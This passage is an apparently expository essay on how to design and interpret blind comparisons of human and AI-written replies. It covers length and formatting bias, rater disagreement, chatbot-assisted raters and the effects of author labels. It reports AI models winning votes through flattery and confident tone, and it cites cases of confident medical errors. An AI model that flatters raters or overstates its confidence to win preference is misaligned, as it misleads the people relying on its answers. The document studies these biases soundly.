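Many researchers treat disagreement as noise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human choices for training models, had three to five people judge each pair. It excluded pairs where even the three closest judgments differed by more than two points, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a practical reason for such filtering. It found that models trained to predict people's choices relied on superficial features, such as text format, when their training data mixed pairs reflecting opposite preferences.

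Discussion can also resolve much of the disagreement between raters. The OpenAI researchers who worked on summaries agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Discussion should have helped less if they had disagreed only because their tastes differed. However, some of the agreement after discussion may have come from colleagues giving way to one another out of politeness.

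In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue instead that researchers should preserve disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). They cite an analysis of two preference collections in which people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained less than a quarter of those disagreements. They want researchers to publish each person's choices, much as courts issue one binding ruling but also record the dissenting opinions.

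The instructions that raters receive already favour treating disagreement either as error or as a real difference in taste. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries had to rely solely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value, which lets differences in taste show up in the votes. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, which encourages everyone to apply the same standard. A low kappa would therefore be a failure for InstructGPT, but in the 2025 study it could be evidence that people's tastes differ.

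*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) takes the middle position that only some disagreement is interesting and that labels always contain noise. Ghafouri and colleagues go further and question whether every vote expresses a preference. They draw on a 1964 study of public opinion in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. If a rater had no opinion, keeping their vote doesn't help preserve the diversity of human values.

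Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, which suggests that inattention is not the only cause. They also found that consistent and inconsistent raters give different ratings on average, which makes it harder to correct for unreliable raters statistically. In one dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the gap between the two groups may be arithmetic, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, removing inconsistent raters changes whose opinions are counted as well as reducing noise.

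Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of items to find out which disagreements are stable. In the sourdough comparison, a baker who picks the short reply both times probably prefers short replies, and one who switches may not care. But repeating items can't show that one consistent baker took "better" to mean more informative while another took it to mean more reassuring. Researchers would have to ask for their reasons or word the question more precisely.

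## What besides quality moves a rater's choice?

Raters can agree closely even when they are responding to something other than quality, such as length. Critics suspected this had happened in the best-known comparison of human and machine replies, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023).

In December 2022, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. They compared its replies with those of physicians whose credentials the forum's moderators had checked. Three health professionals judged each pair, shown in random order and without names, and preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 votes. By the judges' average ratings, 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies were good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

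ChatGPT also wrote four times as much, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52. One person asked whether bleach splashed in the eye could make them go blind. The physician wrote that it sounded fine, advised flushing the eye and mentioned Poison Control. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply, which also covered how long to rinse, what to use if there was no clean water, and which symptoms needed a doctor.

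Mirella Lapata, a language-processing researcher, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* that without a control for length, nobody could know whether the raters had judged style or content. Ayers and colleagues had partly checked the effect of length. ChatGPT's win rate fell to 71.4% against the longer half of the physicians' replies and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. But the longest quarter included replies as short as about 62 words, so most of those replies were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's.

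Critics also doubted that the volunteers' answers showed what physicians can do. Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023), in *Machine-Made Empathy?*, point out that the physicians wrote in the casual style of a social network, while ChatGPT used its standard chat tone. They suggest that telling ChatGPT to answer like a Reddit user would have made the comparison fairer.

The raters also didn't check accuracy separately. One question came from a person who had swallowed a toothpick. The physician answered that it had probably reached the intestines, while ChatGPT's reply said that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had left the digestive system. James Davenport, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, considered the physician's answer more accurate, but all three raters chose ChatGPT's. The raters were co-authors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge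 could have biased them.

### Did later comparisons answer the objections?

Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, dealt with length by telling three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the physicians' average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 136 and 140 words, but Claude averaged 198. Cancer specialists still rated the two GPT models higher for quality, at 3.25 and 3.52 out of 5 against 3.00 for the physicians, so length can't explain the whole advantage. But the lengths were close only on average. The physicians' replies varied in length about five times as much as GPT-3.5's, so the replies in many individual pairs must still have differed in length.

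In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether better human references would change the result. They took 263 questions and answers from a Chinese book on inflammatory bowel disease, in which specialists had written most of the answers. Three doctors and three patients compared these answers with replies from GPT-3.5, the same generation of model that had beaten the Reddit volunteers. This time it won 48.4% of 1,578 votes (interval 45.9% to 50.9%), which is parity within a five-point margin. The interval should be somewhat wider, because it was calculated as if the six votes on each question were independent. The patients had not read the book, but Yan and colleagues mention no such rule for the doctors, who were also co-authors.

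GPT-3.5 did far worse against the drug information service of a German university hospital. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions, mostly from physicians and about particular patients. The service's staff typically spend 30 to 120 minutes on a reply, and a senior physician approves it. Three physicians preferred the service's reply in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 pairs, even though its median length was 77 words and GPT-3.5's was 186. The raters recognised GPT-3.5's replies almost every time, so the comparison was hardly blind. But GPT-3.5 also described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and an error like that is a good reason to reject a reply whoever wrote it.

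Both studies used a model from 2023. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the physician-written ones on every criterion, including accuracy. This better answers the objection about hurried volunteers, but OpenAI, which sells the model, gives no win rate and doesn't say whether the panel was blind.

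An earlier OpenAI test had a similar result. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, and physicians with unlimited time scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. These scores come from checking replies against detailed criteria, not from raters choosing between two replies.

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) scored accuracy separately. Sixteen physicians judged replies in 85 cases without knowing their source. All four versions of the AI system beat the physician's reply overall, but the lead on accuracy was small, 2.45 against 2.28 out of 3, and some AI replies scored below the physician's. The raters in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* also favoured the machine, giving its replies 4.37 out of 5 for quality and the clinicians'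 3.58. However, a small recent study in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found no clear winner.

Patients and the public often prefer the machine's text too. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 195 of 275 Australians (70.9%) would rather have received an AI's summary of a consultation than a general practitioner's. But they all compared the same two summaries, and they might have preferred a different practitioner's summary to the AI's.

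Length remains a problem when comparing counselling replies. The chatbots in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* used an average of 1,415 words, compared with 393 for the therapists. People in *When ELIZA meets therapists* rated ChatGPT's replies 1.63 standard deviations above those of therapists, but were barely better than chance at telling who had written them. A simple bias towards a known author is therefore unlikely, but they may still have preferred a certain style.

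The later comparisons suggest that the 78.6% exaggerated how well the ChatGPT of 2022 compared with physicians at their best. Newer models probably do beat many carefully written medical replies. Even a reply that wins may not be ready to send, though. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often judged the drafts at least as good as clinicians' own messages, but in real clinics few clinicians used them, and those who did nearly always had to edit them first.

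### The order of the replies

A rater in a hurry may stop reading once the first reply seems good enough, or remember the second one better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for such an effect in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous models. The reply labelled A won 49.94% of the time. With that many votes, an overall advantage of even half a percentage point would have shown up.

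Zilinskas and colleagues also attribute the even split to how the data were balanced, which could have hidden a small effect. The overall figure could also be near 50% because some raters favour the first reply and others the second. Randomizing the order keeps these habits from giving an advantage to either the human or the machine replies, and showing a few pairs again in the opposite order would reveal which raters have these habits.

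### Length and formatting

A longer reply is more likely to contain what the rater was looking for, and it can look as if more effort went into it. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a language model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the models' answers blind. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner.

Some of that 72% reflects which models wrote the long answers. One weak model's answers were typically only about 45 words (61 tokens). When Huang and colleagues allowed for the models' overall strength and for formatting, the estimated effect of length was modest and could have been zero. In HUMAINE, Prolific found that wordier replies lost slightly more often, but it measured wordiness with scores from a language model, which may have reflected padding as well as length.

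Headings, lists and bold text make a reply easier to scan and can make ordinary content look well organised. These features tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a reply with more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning when they considered bold text alone. The figure dropped to 19% when they accounted for other formatting, and to about 11% when they also accounted for length and language. For lists, it dropped from 16.8% to 1.7%, which chance could explain.

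The table shows how such effects would shift the votes on a pair of replies that would otherwise split them evenly. Each row is for a difference of one standard deviation, which is roughly typical of two replies in the same data, after adjusting for the strength of the models.

| What one reply has more of | Data | Change in its odds | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | Compar:IA | +16.8% | 53.9% |
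| Flattery | HUMAINE | +12% | 52.8% |
| Bold text | Compar:IA | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | Compar:IA | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | Compar:IA | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Wordiness | HUMAINE | −4% | 49.0% |
| Well-calibrated confidence | HUMAINE | −9% | 47.6% |

These seemingly small effects come from comparisons between models, which write in fairly similar ways. Forum regulars hardly ever use headings or bold text, so the machine's reply nearly always has more of both. If the machine's reply were two standard deviations longer and had two standard deviations more bold text, the same effects would raise its win rate from 50% to about 59%.

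Before the vote, researchers can reduce the problem by giving both writers the same word limit and showing both replies as plain text. The limit has to be enforced, as Claude's 198 words showed. Cutting a finished reply is riskier because it may remove a useful sentence.

Another remedy is to subtract points for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) does this for HealthBench scores, which also tend to rise with length:

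adjusted score = score − rate × (characters − 2,000)

On HealthBench Hard, the length penalty is 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. The medical model KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer, so it lost more than 16 points and ended up with 25.25. The penalty moved it from ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to behind both. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of rate, and HealthBench Professional uses a lower one, 2.94 points per 1,000 characters.

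### Confidence and flattery

Raters who can't check a claim may take a confident tone as a sign that the writer knows the answer. Prolific found that replies whose confidence better matched the evidence were slightly less likely to win. The toothpick replies may be an example, since the physician wrote only that "chances are" the toothpick had moved on. The remedy is to have someone who knows the subject check the claims separately, and to report the error rate next to the win rate.

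Flattery sways raters who like being praised or agreed with. In Prolific's raw data, the more flattering reply had 33% higher odds of winning. Adjusting for model strength reduced this advantage to 12%. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to flatter, but this is puzzling because weak models lose more often, which should have made flattery look less effective in the raw data.

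HUMAINE's participants judged replies to their own messages, so they were the ones being flattered. Someone who judges replies to a stranger's sourdough question has less reason to enjoy the compliments and may be less susceptible to flattery, but also knows less about what the baker needed. Researchers can also include messages with a mistaken belief, such as "Sugar is better for my starter than flour, isn't it?", and check whether the reply corrects it, though this works only if the rater knows the answer.

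### Mistakes that raters miss

Expertise doesn't guarantee that a rater will notice an error. In the drug information study, a specialist with 23 years of experience found factual errors in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 replies, a doctor with four years found them in 23, and a doctor with one year found them in 32. Krichevsky and colleagues report low agreement about errors (0.49 on a measure similar to kappa) but high agreement about which reply was better (0.94). The missed errors made little difference there because the physicians' replies won anyway, but they could decide a closer comparison.

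The patients who judged the bowel disease answers thought ChatGPT's were slightly more accurate, while the doctors thought the specialists' were. Yan and colleagues suspect that patients lack the knowledge to notice convincing mistakes. In one mistake, ChatGPT confused the names of common drugs with the scientific names of mosquitoes.

Researchers can give raters more time, reference works and a separate question about accuracy. They can also plant errors in the replies to see whether raters catch them, as translation researchers do. Anthony Cohn, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggested the same test for doctors who check AI drafts. If raters miss half the planted errors, a high win rate is weak evidence that the replies are correct.

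### Taking style out of the result

Researchers can also correct for style after the vote. Chatbot Arena introduced such a correction, called style control, for its model rankings in 2024. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) sums up its purpose as a question: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" For a single model compared with human writers, the calculation would be:

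log-odds of a machine win = a + b × L + c × F

L = (machine's words − human's words) / (machine's words + human's words)

F is the difference in formatting, which researchers can measure by counting headings, list items or bold passages. A computer finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the votes. The number a is the preference that remains when the replies have the same length and formatting.

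In the sourdough example, the model's reply has 48 words and the regular's has 16, so L is 32 / 64, or 0.5. Suppose the machine wins 70% of pairs in which its reply is three times as long, as it is here, but 55% of pairs with equally long replies. Then b is about 1.3 and a is 0.2, which corresponds to the 55% win rate. If most of the machine's replies are three times as long, the raw win rate will be close to 70%.

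In *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained version by 1,182 rating points to 1,161, which corresponds to a 53% win rate. The lead almost disappeared, at 1,095 to 1,094, after Huang and colleagues applied style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. On Compar:IA, Mistral Large dropped from 3rd to 24th place when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted only for formatting. When they included all their features, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places.

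The method needs some pairs in which the replies are similar in length. If the machine's reply is always much longer, the method has to extrapolate to equal length. Suppose the machine wins 80% of pairs when its reply is five times as long and 70% when it is three times as long. The formula predicts a win rate of 32% at equal length. If the second figure were 75%, the prediction would be 56%. A five-point change, which chance could easily produce in a small study, would therefore change which side is predicted to win more often at equal length. The Reddit physicians wrote so briefly that correcting their results for length would run into this problem.

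The effects of style also vary from one set of votes to the next. In *RSI Arena*, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by about 18% in the first round and about 48% in the second. For bold text, the increase fell from 25% to about zero. The margins of error are wide, but researchers can't apply one study's correction for style to another.

### When style is part of quality

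Even a precise correction for length or formatting can remove real differences in quality. The warning about pink and orange streaks adds ten words to the sourdough reply and is one of the best reasons to choose that reply. In a comparison at equal length, those words don't count in the model's favor unless it cuts something else. Numbered steps may also make a recipe easier to follow while baking.

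Readers sometimes want more text. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of replies to questions about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 1 was far too short, 3 was ideal and 5 was far too long. The physicians' replies averaged 2.4 and the machine's averaged 3.4, which was slightly too long but closer to the ideal. Treating all of the machine's extra length as an unfair advantage would penalise something patients wanted.

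Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that their adjusted ranking matched the results of other tests of models' abilities more closely than the raw ranking did. They recommend publishing the two side by side. This is sensible because the raw win rate shows which reply people choose as written, and the adjusted one shows how much of that choice is associated with style, though neither shows how much of the style was useful.

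An experiment can come closer to separating the two. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 physicians compared answers from four AI systems. About two thirds of them, chosen at random, saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations. A difference between the groups too large to be chance would therefore be an effect of showing the citations. Researchers could do the same with the sourdough reply by showing some raters a numbered list and others the same words in a paragraph. They would still have to find out whether the list helps people feed their starter or only looks helpful.

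### Raters who ask a chatbot

A paid rater can finish faster by pasting both replies into a chatbot and copying its choice. Careless votes pull the machine's win rate towards 50%, but copied votes pull it towards the rate at which the chatbot chooses the machine's reply. Suppose people choose the machine's reply 45% of the time and a chatbot chooses it 80% of the time. If a fifth of the votes are copied from the chatbot, the machine's observed win rate is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 80% = 52%, so the machine appears to win even though people chose the human's reply more often.

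The usual checks are unlikely to catch raters who let a chatbot choose for them. Voters in *RSI Arena* passed 100 of 102 attention checks, but a chatbot could easily pass those too. Agreement between raters can rise, because two people who use the same chatbot will often get the same answer. Asking for a written reason doesn't help much, since the chatbot can supply one.

The best-known estimate of how many crowdworkers do this comes from a writing task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and the finished text that 33–46% had used a language model. The share among raters could be lower, because clicking on a reply takes less effort than writing a summary, or higher, because chatbots have become much more common since then. Raters who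 only click also leave no text to examine for signs of a language model.

In a follow-up experiment, around 30% of workers used a language model when they had no instructions about it. That share fell by about half when the researchers asked them not to use one and made it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste. Raters can still photograph the screen, so a study that depends on a difference of a few points may need to supervise some of them as they vote and compare the win rate from their votes with the rate from everyone else's.

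## Does hiding the author work?

Researchers hide the author because a name alone can change a rater's choice. They measure this label effect by showing raters the same texts under different names.

### What a name does to the vote

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these passages in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which version better matched a given style, such as science fiction or Cockney. Each person judged five pairs, and which names they saw was random.

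| Names shown to the rater | GPT-4's version chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

With the names hidden, GPT-4 had a small but clear lead over Queneau. With the correct names shown, the lead disappeared, and the result would have counted as parity. The two results are 7.5 points apart. Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the 13.7 points between correct and swapped names. Their figure is larger because swapping the names turns the bias in the machine's favour, whereas hiding them only removes it. The margin of error on the 13.7 points is about 4.5, or a little more after allowing for each person casting five votes.

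Part of the effect may come from Queneau's fame, since the labels named both Queneau and GPT-4. Haverals and Martin tried neutral labels only on language models, whose bias was about as large as before. People also didn't always prefer the version labeled as Queneau's. One exercise forbids the letter e, and GPT-4's version contains nine e's. Twelve of 31 people chose that version under GPT-4's name, and six of 33 chose it under Queneau's. Chance could explain the difference, but a name probably matters less when raters can check a rule.

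Language models were far more sensitive to the names. When 13 of them judged the same pairs, they chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without names, 29.8% with the correct names and 64.1% with swapped names. Their stated reasons also changed. GPT-4o Mini praised the imaginative setting of Queneau's science-fiction passage under the correct names, but found the same passage too absurd when it was labeled as AI-written. Researchers who use an automated judge therefore need to keep authors' names out of its prompt.

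Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a similar experiment with six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. They published it as *Bot or not* in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. Each participant read and rated one story, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Participants rated ChatGPT's stories higher for quality and absorption, and they rated stories higher on both when they believed a person had written them.

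Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT led by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. There were three stories on each side, so that lead could easily depend on which stories the researchers picked. The label effect is more reliable in this respect, because readers rated the same stories under both labels.

News reports give different figures for the size of the study. The published paper has 1,682 people in the labelling experiment and 905 in two further experiments on guessing the author, for a total of 2,587. The preprint had 1,498 in the labelling experiment. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports "near-2,000" participants, which matches neither the labelling experiment nor the total. Il Foglio gives the correct 1,682 but says each person read all six stories. Each person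 read only one, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East explains in *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

Naming the author can also remove a machine's lead in ratings of empathy. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, people shared a story of their own and then rated how much they empathised with other stories. When the authors weren't named, stories that ChatGPT wrote in response averaged 4.30, and existing stories by people averaged 3.96. When the authors were named, the averages were 4.02 and 3.93, too close to tell apart. The gap shrank almost entirely because people rated ChatGPT's stories lower, while ratings of the human stories hardly changed.

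The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* also reports the label effect, in an experiment with swapped labels. In the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026), people found the same creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped write it.

Sometimes, though, a win rate is more useful when the judges know who wrote each reply. A clinic that plans to tell patients when a machine has drafted a reply would learn more from a comparison with correctly labelled replies, because its patients will also know who wrote what they're reading.

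### Can raters tell anyway?

Hiding the author's name doesn't hide the writing style. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that dashes, first-person phrasing or a mention of the model's own name could have revealed the identity of some models in GDPval. Wang and colleagues found that raters recognised nearly every human answer on Zhihu, and measured how often raters recognise human writing in other kinds of text. They used 16 datasets in nine languages, with machine text from 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

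Their 19 annotators, who ranged from fourth-year undergraduates to postdocs, all had experience with language models and read texts in their native languages. In most of the tests they saw a human text and a machine text and had to pick the human one. They were right 87.6% of the time on average, but their accuracy varied widely:

| Texts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| English summaries of peer reviews | 99.8% |
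| Chinese forum answers | 98–100% |
| Chinese student essays | 97–98% |
| News in six languages | 80–100% |
| Summaries in Arabic and Russian | 80–82% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia articles | 80% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia articles | 51% |
| Arabic tweets | 50% |

Blind comparisons often use answers to questions, which were among the easiest texts to recognise. Tweets give a reader few clues, and Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it.

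A stronger model wasn't always harder to spot. One annotator recognised 88% of the Italian news articles written by Anita, a small model adapted for Italian, and 100% of those by GPT-4o. But in the Arabic tweets, GPT-4o was harder to recognise than the other model. These results don't show whether models from late 2026 would be easier or harder to identify.

Seeing two texts side by side probably helps people tell which one a machine wrote. Annotators did much worse in the two tests that gave them a single text, one with Arabic tweets and one with Russian summaries. Wang and colleagues think the format explains part of the gap, though tweets and summaries may also be harder to judge. This is a problem for blind pairwise comparison, which always shows the rater two texts.

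Wang and colleagues chose specialists to find out how well people can do at best, and most readers do worse. In the guessing experiments of *Bot or not*, participants who read both a human and a machine story were no better than chance at telling which was which. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI did better, while expertise in fiction made no clear difference. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people guessed whether a person or a model had written the justification for a choice, and they were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time.

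Whether a comparison is blind depends on the raters as well as the texts. An experienced baker who never uses chatbots might judge two replies about sourdough without recognising which one a machine wrote, while a programmer who uses chatbots all day might recognise it at once. Researchers who recruit subject experts can ask how often each one uses a chatbot and check whether heavy users vote differently.

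### Removing the signs

Wang and colleagues' annotators noticed that human texts contained more concrete details, such as names, dates, exact places and web links. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and mood, and sometimes had typos. Machine texts were tidier, with bullet points and bold type, and tended to be neutral or cheerful. They often missed regional and religious nuances, and some contained stray words from another language.

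The annotators then wrote new prompts that told the models to avoid these signs. The prompts asked for specific details, less formulaic structure and more variety, and ruled out features such as bullet points. When the same annotators repeated the task on 13 of the datasets, their accuracy fell on every one, to an average of 72.5%. The earlier average of 87.6% covered all 16 datasets, so the 15-point drop is approximate.

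An accuracy of 72.5% still leaves a lot of recognition. If every test had been a choice between two texts, and annotators guessed whenever they didn't recognise the author, the share they recognised would be:

share recognised = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this formula, annotators recognised the author in 75% of the original pairs and 45% of the pairs with rewritten machine text. Other raters might have recognised fewer, because these annotators had helped write the new prompts and knew which signs the models were supposed to avoid.

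Some signs of machine writing remained under the new prompts. The Arabic tweets now mentioned everyday troubles, but they often ended in irrelevant hashtags and were sometimes oddly optimistic. The Chinese essays still ordered their points with "firstly", "then", "moreover" and "finally". Peer reviews stayed formulaic and similar in length, despite instructions to vary them. A rater might mistake one such review for a human's but will notice the pattern after reading twenty.

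### Does recognising the author change the choice?

Wang and colleagues also had ten annotators choose the text they liked best, using six datasets. Human text won about half the time overall. It generally won on the Chinese answers and essays, where annotators nearly always recognised it. One Russian annotator, who had recognised every human news article, also preferred the human articles. Machine text won at least two thirds of the time on the Russian and Arabic summaries and the Arabic tweets, where annotators had more trouble telling human from machine text.

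These results are less favorable to the machine than they seem. The annotators chose among one human text and two machine texts, one from the original prompt and one from the rewritten prompt, or rejected all three. Someone who picked one of the three texts at random would choose a machine text two thirds of the time, so a two-thirds share is roughly what we would expect if annotators had no preference. If they chose the human text half the time, that exceeds the one third expected by chance.

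Wang and colleagues suspect that a bias towards fellow humans explains these choices, but annotators who didn't care about the author could have made the same ones. Concrete details make a human text easier to recognise and may also make it better. The annotators gave good reasons for their preference that didn't depend on who wrote the essays. They found the human essays more sincere and coherent, and complained that the machine's essays jumped between topics and repeated their titles to seem connected.

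The datasets also favour different writers. A summary mainly has to be clear and complete, and language models are good at that, while a good essay needs an idea of its own. If the machine wrote better summaries and worse essays, its share of preferences would rise and fall in the same way even if no annotator could tell who wrote what. Preference may also influence guesses about authorship, since readers often assume that a person wrote the text they like better. On the emotional Zhihu questions, most annotators preferred the machine's answers even though they were good at recognising the human ones.

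To test whether recognition causes the preference, researchers have to change what raters know without changing the text. Haverals and Martin did this with labels, and the machine's text did 7.5 points worse when the names were correct. In Wang and colleagues' study, the human text's share ranged from a third or less on the summaries and tweets to half or more on the Chinese texts, a gap of at least 17 points. The two studies used different readers and texts, but an effect of 7.5 points would explain less than half of that gap.

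### Asking raters to guess

Clinical trials have the same problem, because patients may work out whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Some trials therefore ask patients at the end which one they think they received. A blind comparison can similarly ask raters, after they have voted, which reply they think a machine wrote. Raters should be able to answer "don't know" so that they don't have to guess.

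The question of which reply a machine wrote has to come after the last vote, because it makes raters look for signs of a machine in every later pair. In Haverals and Martin's blind group, neither the instructions nor the screen mentioned AI. The simplest solution is to ask only about the last pair. Another is to show a few earlier pairs again after the voting, though raters may then notice signs they missed the first time.

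Researchers can summarise the answers in a blinding index:

blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

The index is 0 if right and wrong answers are equally common, and 1 if everyone recognises the machine's reply. Suppose that 240 of 500 raters answer correctly, 160 answer wrongly and 100 don't know. The index is (240 − 160) / 500, or 0.16. If raters who guess are right half the time, about 160 of the 240 correct answers are lucky guesses, and about 80 raters recognise the machine's reply.

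Excluding everyone who guessed right and counting only the other votes would remove twice as many lucky guessers as raters who recognised the machine. It can also badly distort the result when raters assume that the reply they prefer is the human one, much as patients who feel better tend to assume that they got the drug.

The comparison of human and machine translations in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* shows how badly this can go wrong:

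| Reader's guess | Pairs | Machine's version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 17 | 0 |
| Wrong | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

Readers guessed which version was the machine's no better than chance, and mostly seem to have assumed it was the one they liked less. The difference between the two rows therefore isn't good evidence that recognising the machine's version makes readers reject it. Counting only the pairs in which readers guessed wrong would also be misleading, because it would raise the machine's win rate from 37% to 85%.

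The same habit can distort the blinding index. If a machine wins 60% of its comparisons and every rater assumes the winner is human, only 40% of guesses will be right, and the index will be −0.2. A negative index therefore doesn't prove that raters are blind, because some may have recognised the machine while a larger number guessed wrong.

Asking raters how sure they are, and why, can help to separate recognition from guesswork. If the raters who are certain are right 95% of the time, and the unsure ones half the time, the certain ones probably did recognise the machine. A convincing reason is not enough to show recognition. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, which describes a collection of such guesses, warns that polish, repetition and formulaic structure can seem revealing even though human writing contains them too.

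A better safeguard is to show the correct names to a random group of raters. If their votes differ clearly from the blind group's, many of the blind raters can't have known who wrote the replies, because telling people something they already know shouldn't change their choice. The 7.5-point gap in the Queneau experiment is good evidence that many of its blind raters didn't know. A result with no gap would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the blind raters all recognised the machine's replies or that raters didn't care who wrote them.

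With both groups, researchers can also estimate what the result would have been if nobody had recognised the author:

fully blind win rate = (blind group's win rate − k × named group's win rate) / (1 − k)

Here k is the share of the blind group that recognised the machine. In the Queneau experiment, GPT-4's 55.3% would become 56.7% if k had been 16%, and 61.4% if k had been 45%. The formula assumes that raters who recognise an author vote like raters who have seen the name, and that they would otherwise have had the same tastes as everyone else. Heavy chatbot users may well have different tastes, so the adjusted figure should be reported alongside the original, not in place of it.

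None of these methods helps much when nearly everyone recognises the machine-written replies. The German drug information study had hardly any blind votes to compare with the others, so only a separate check of the errors could show that the physicians had good reasons for their choices.

### The price of a better disguise

Removing stylistic clues helps hide the author from raters, but it also changes the text they judge. Deleting a sentence that names the model does little harm. Changing dashes to commas is usually harmless, although it can alter the rhythm. Turning a numbered list into a paragraph is riskier, because raters could vote against the machine's reply for a fault that the researchers introduced.

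The human reply has giveaways too. The forum regular's "Nope, it's just hungry" sounds like a person. Changing it to "No, it requires feeding" would make the author harder to guess, but it would also remove the warmth that might have won the vote.

This sort of editing can't hide some signs of machine writing, because removing them would mean writing a different story. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a study of more than 50,000 machine-written stories by researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind. The machine-written stories explained their themes too much and had tidy, single-track plots, while the characters' choices in human stories were more morally ambiguous.

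Rewriting the prompt changes the reply the model generates, which is fair if users will get the same prompt. Otherwise, the win rate describes a version of the model that nobody uses. The new prompt can raise or lower quality. Wang and colleagues' Russian annotators particularly liked the summaries from the rewritten prompts, while the Arabic annotators preferred those from the original prompts.

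Researchers can separate the two effects of stripping by testing the original and the stripped replies both with and without names. These invented win rates for the machine show how:

| Machine's reply | Correct names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 45% |
| Stripped | 42% | 51% |

When raters see the names, stripping can't hide the author, so the rise in win rate from 40% to 42% suggests that stripping made the reply slightly better. When the names are hidden, stripping raises the win rate by six points. The other four points probably come from raters who no longer recognise the machine. This comparison needs four groups of raters, and each must be large because a four-point difference between two increases takes many more votes to detect than an ordinary four-point lead.

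## What changes when the comparison is repeated over rounds?

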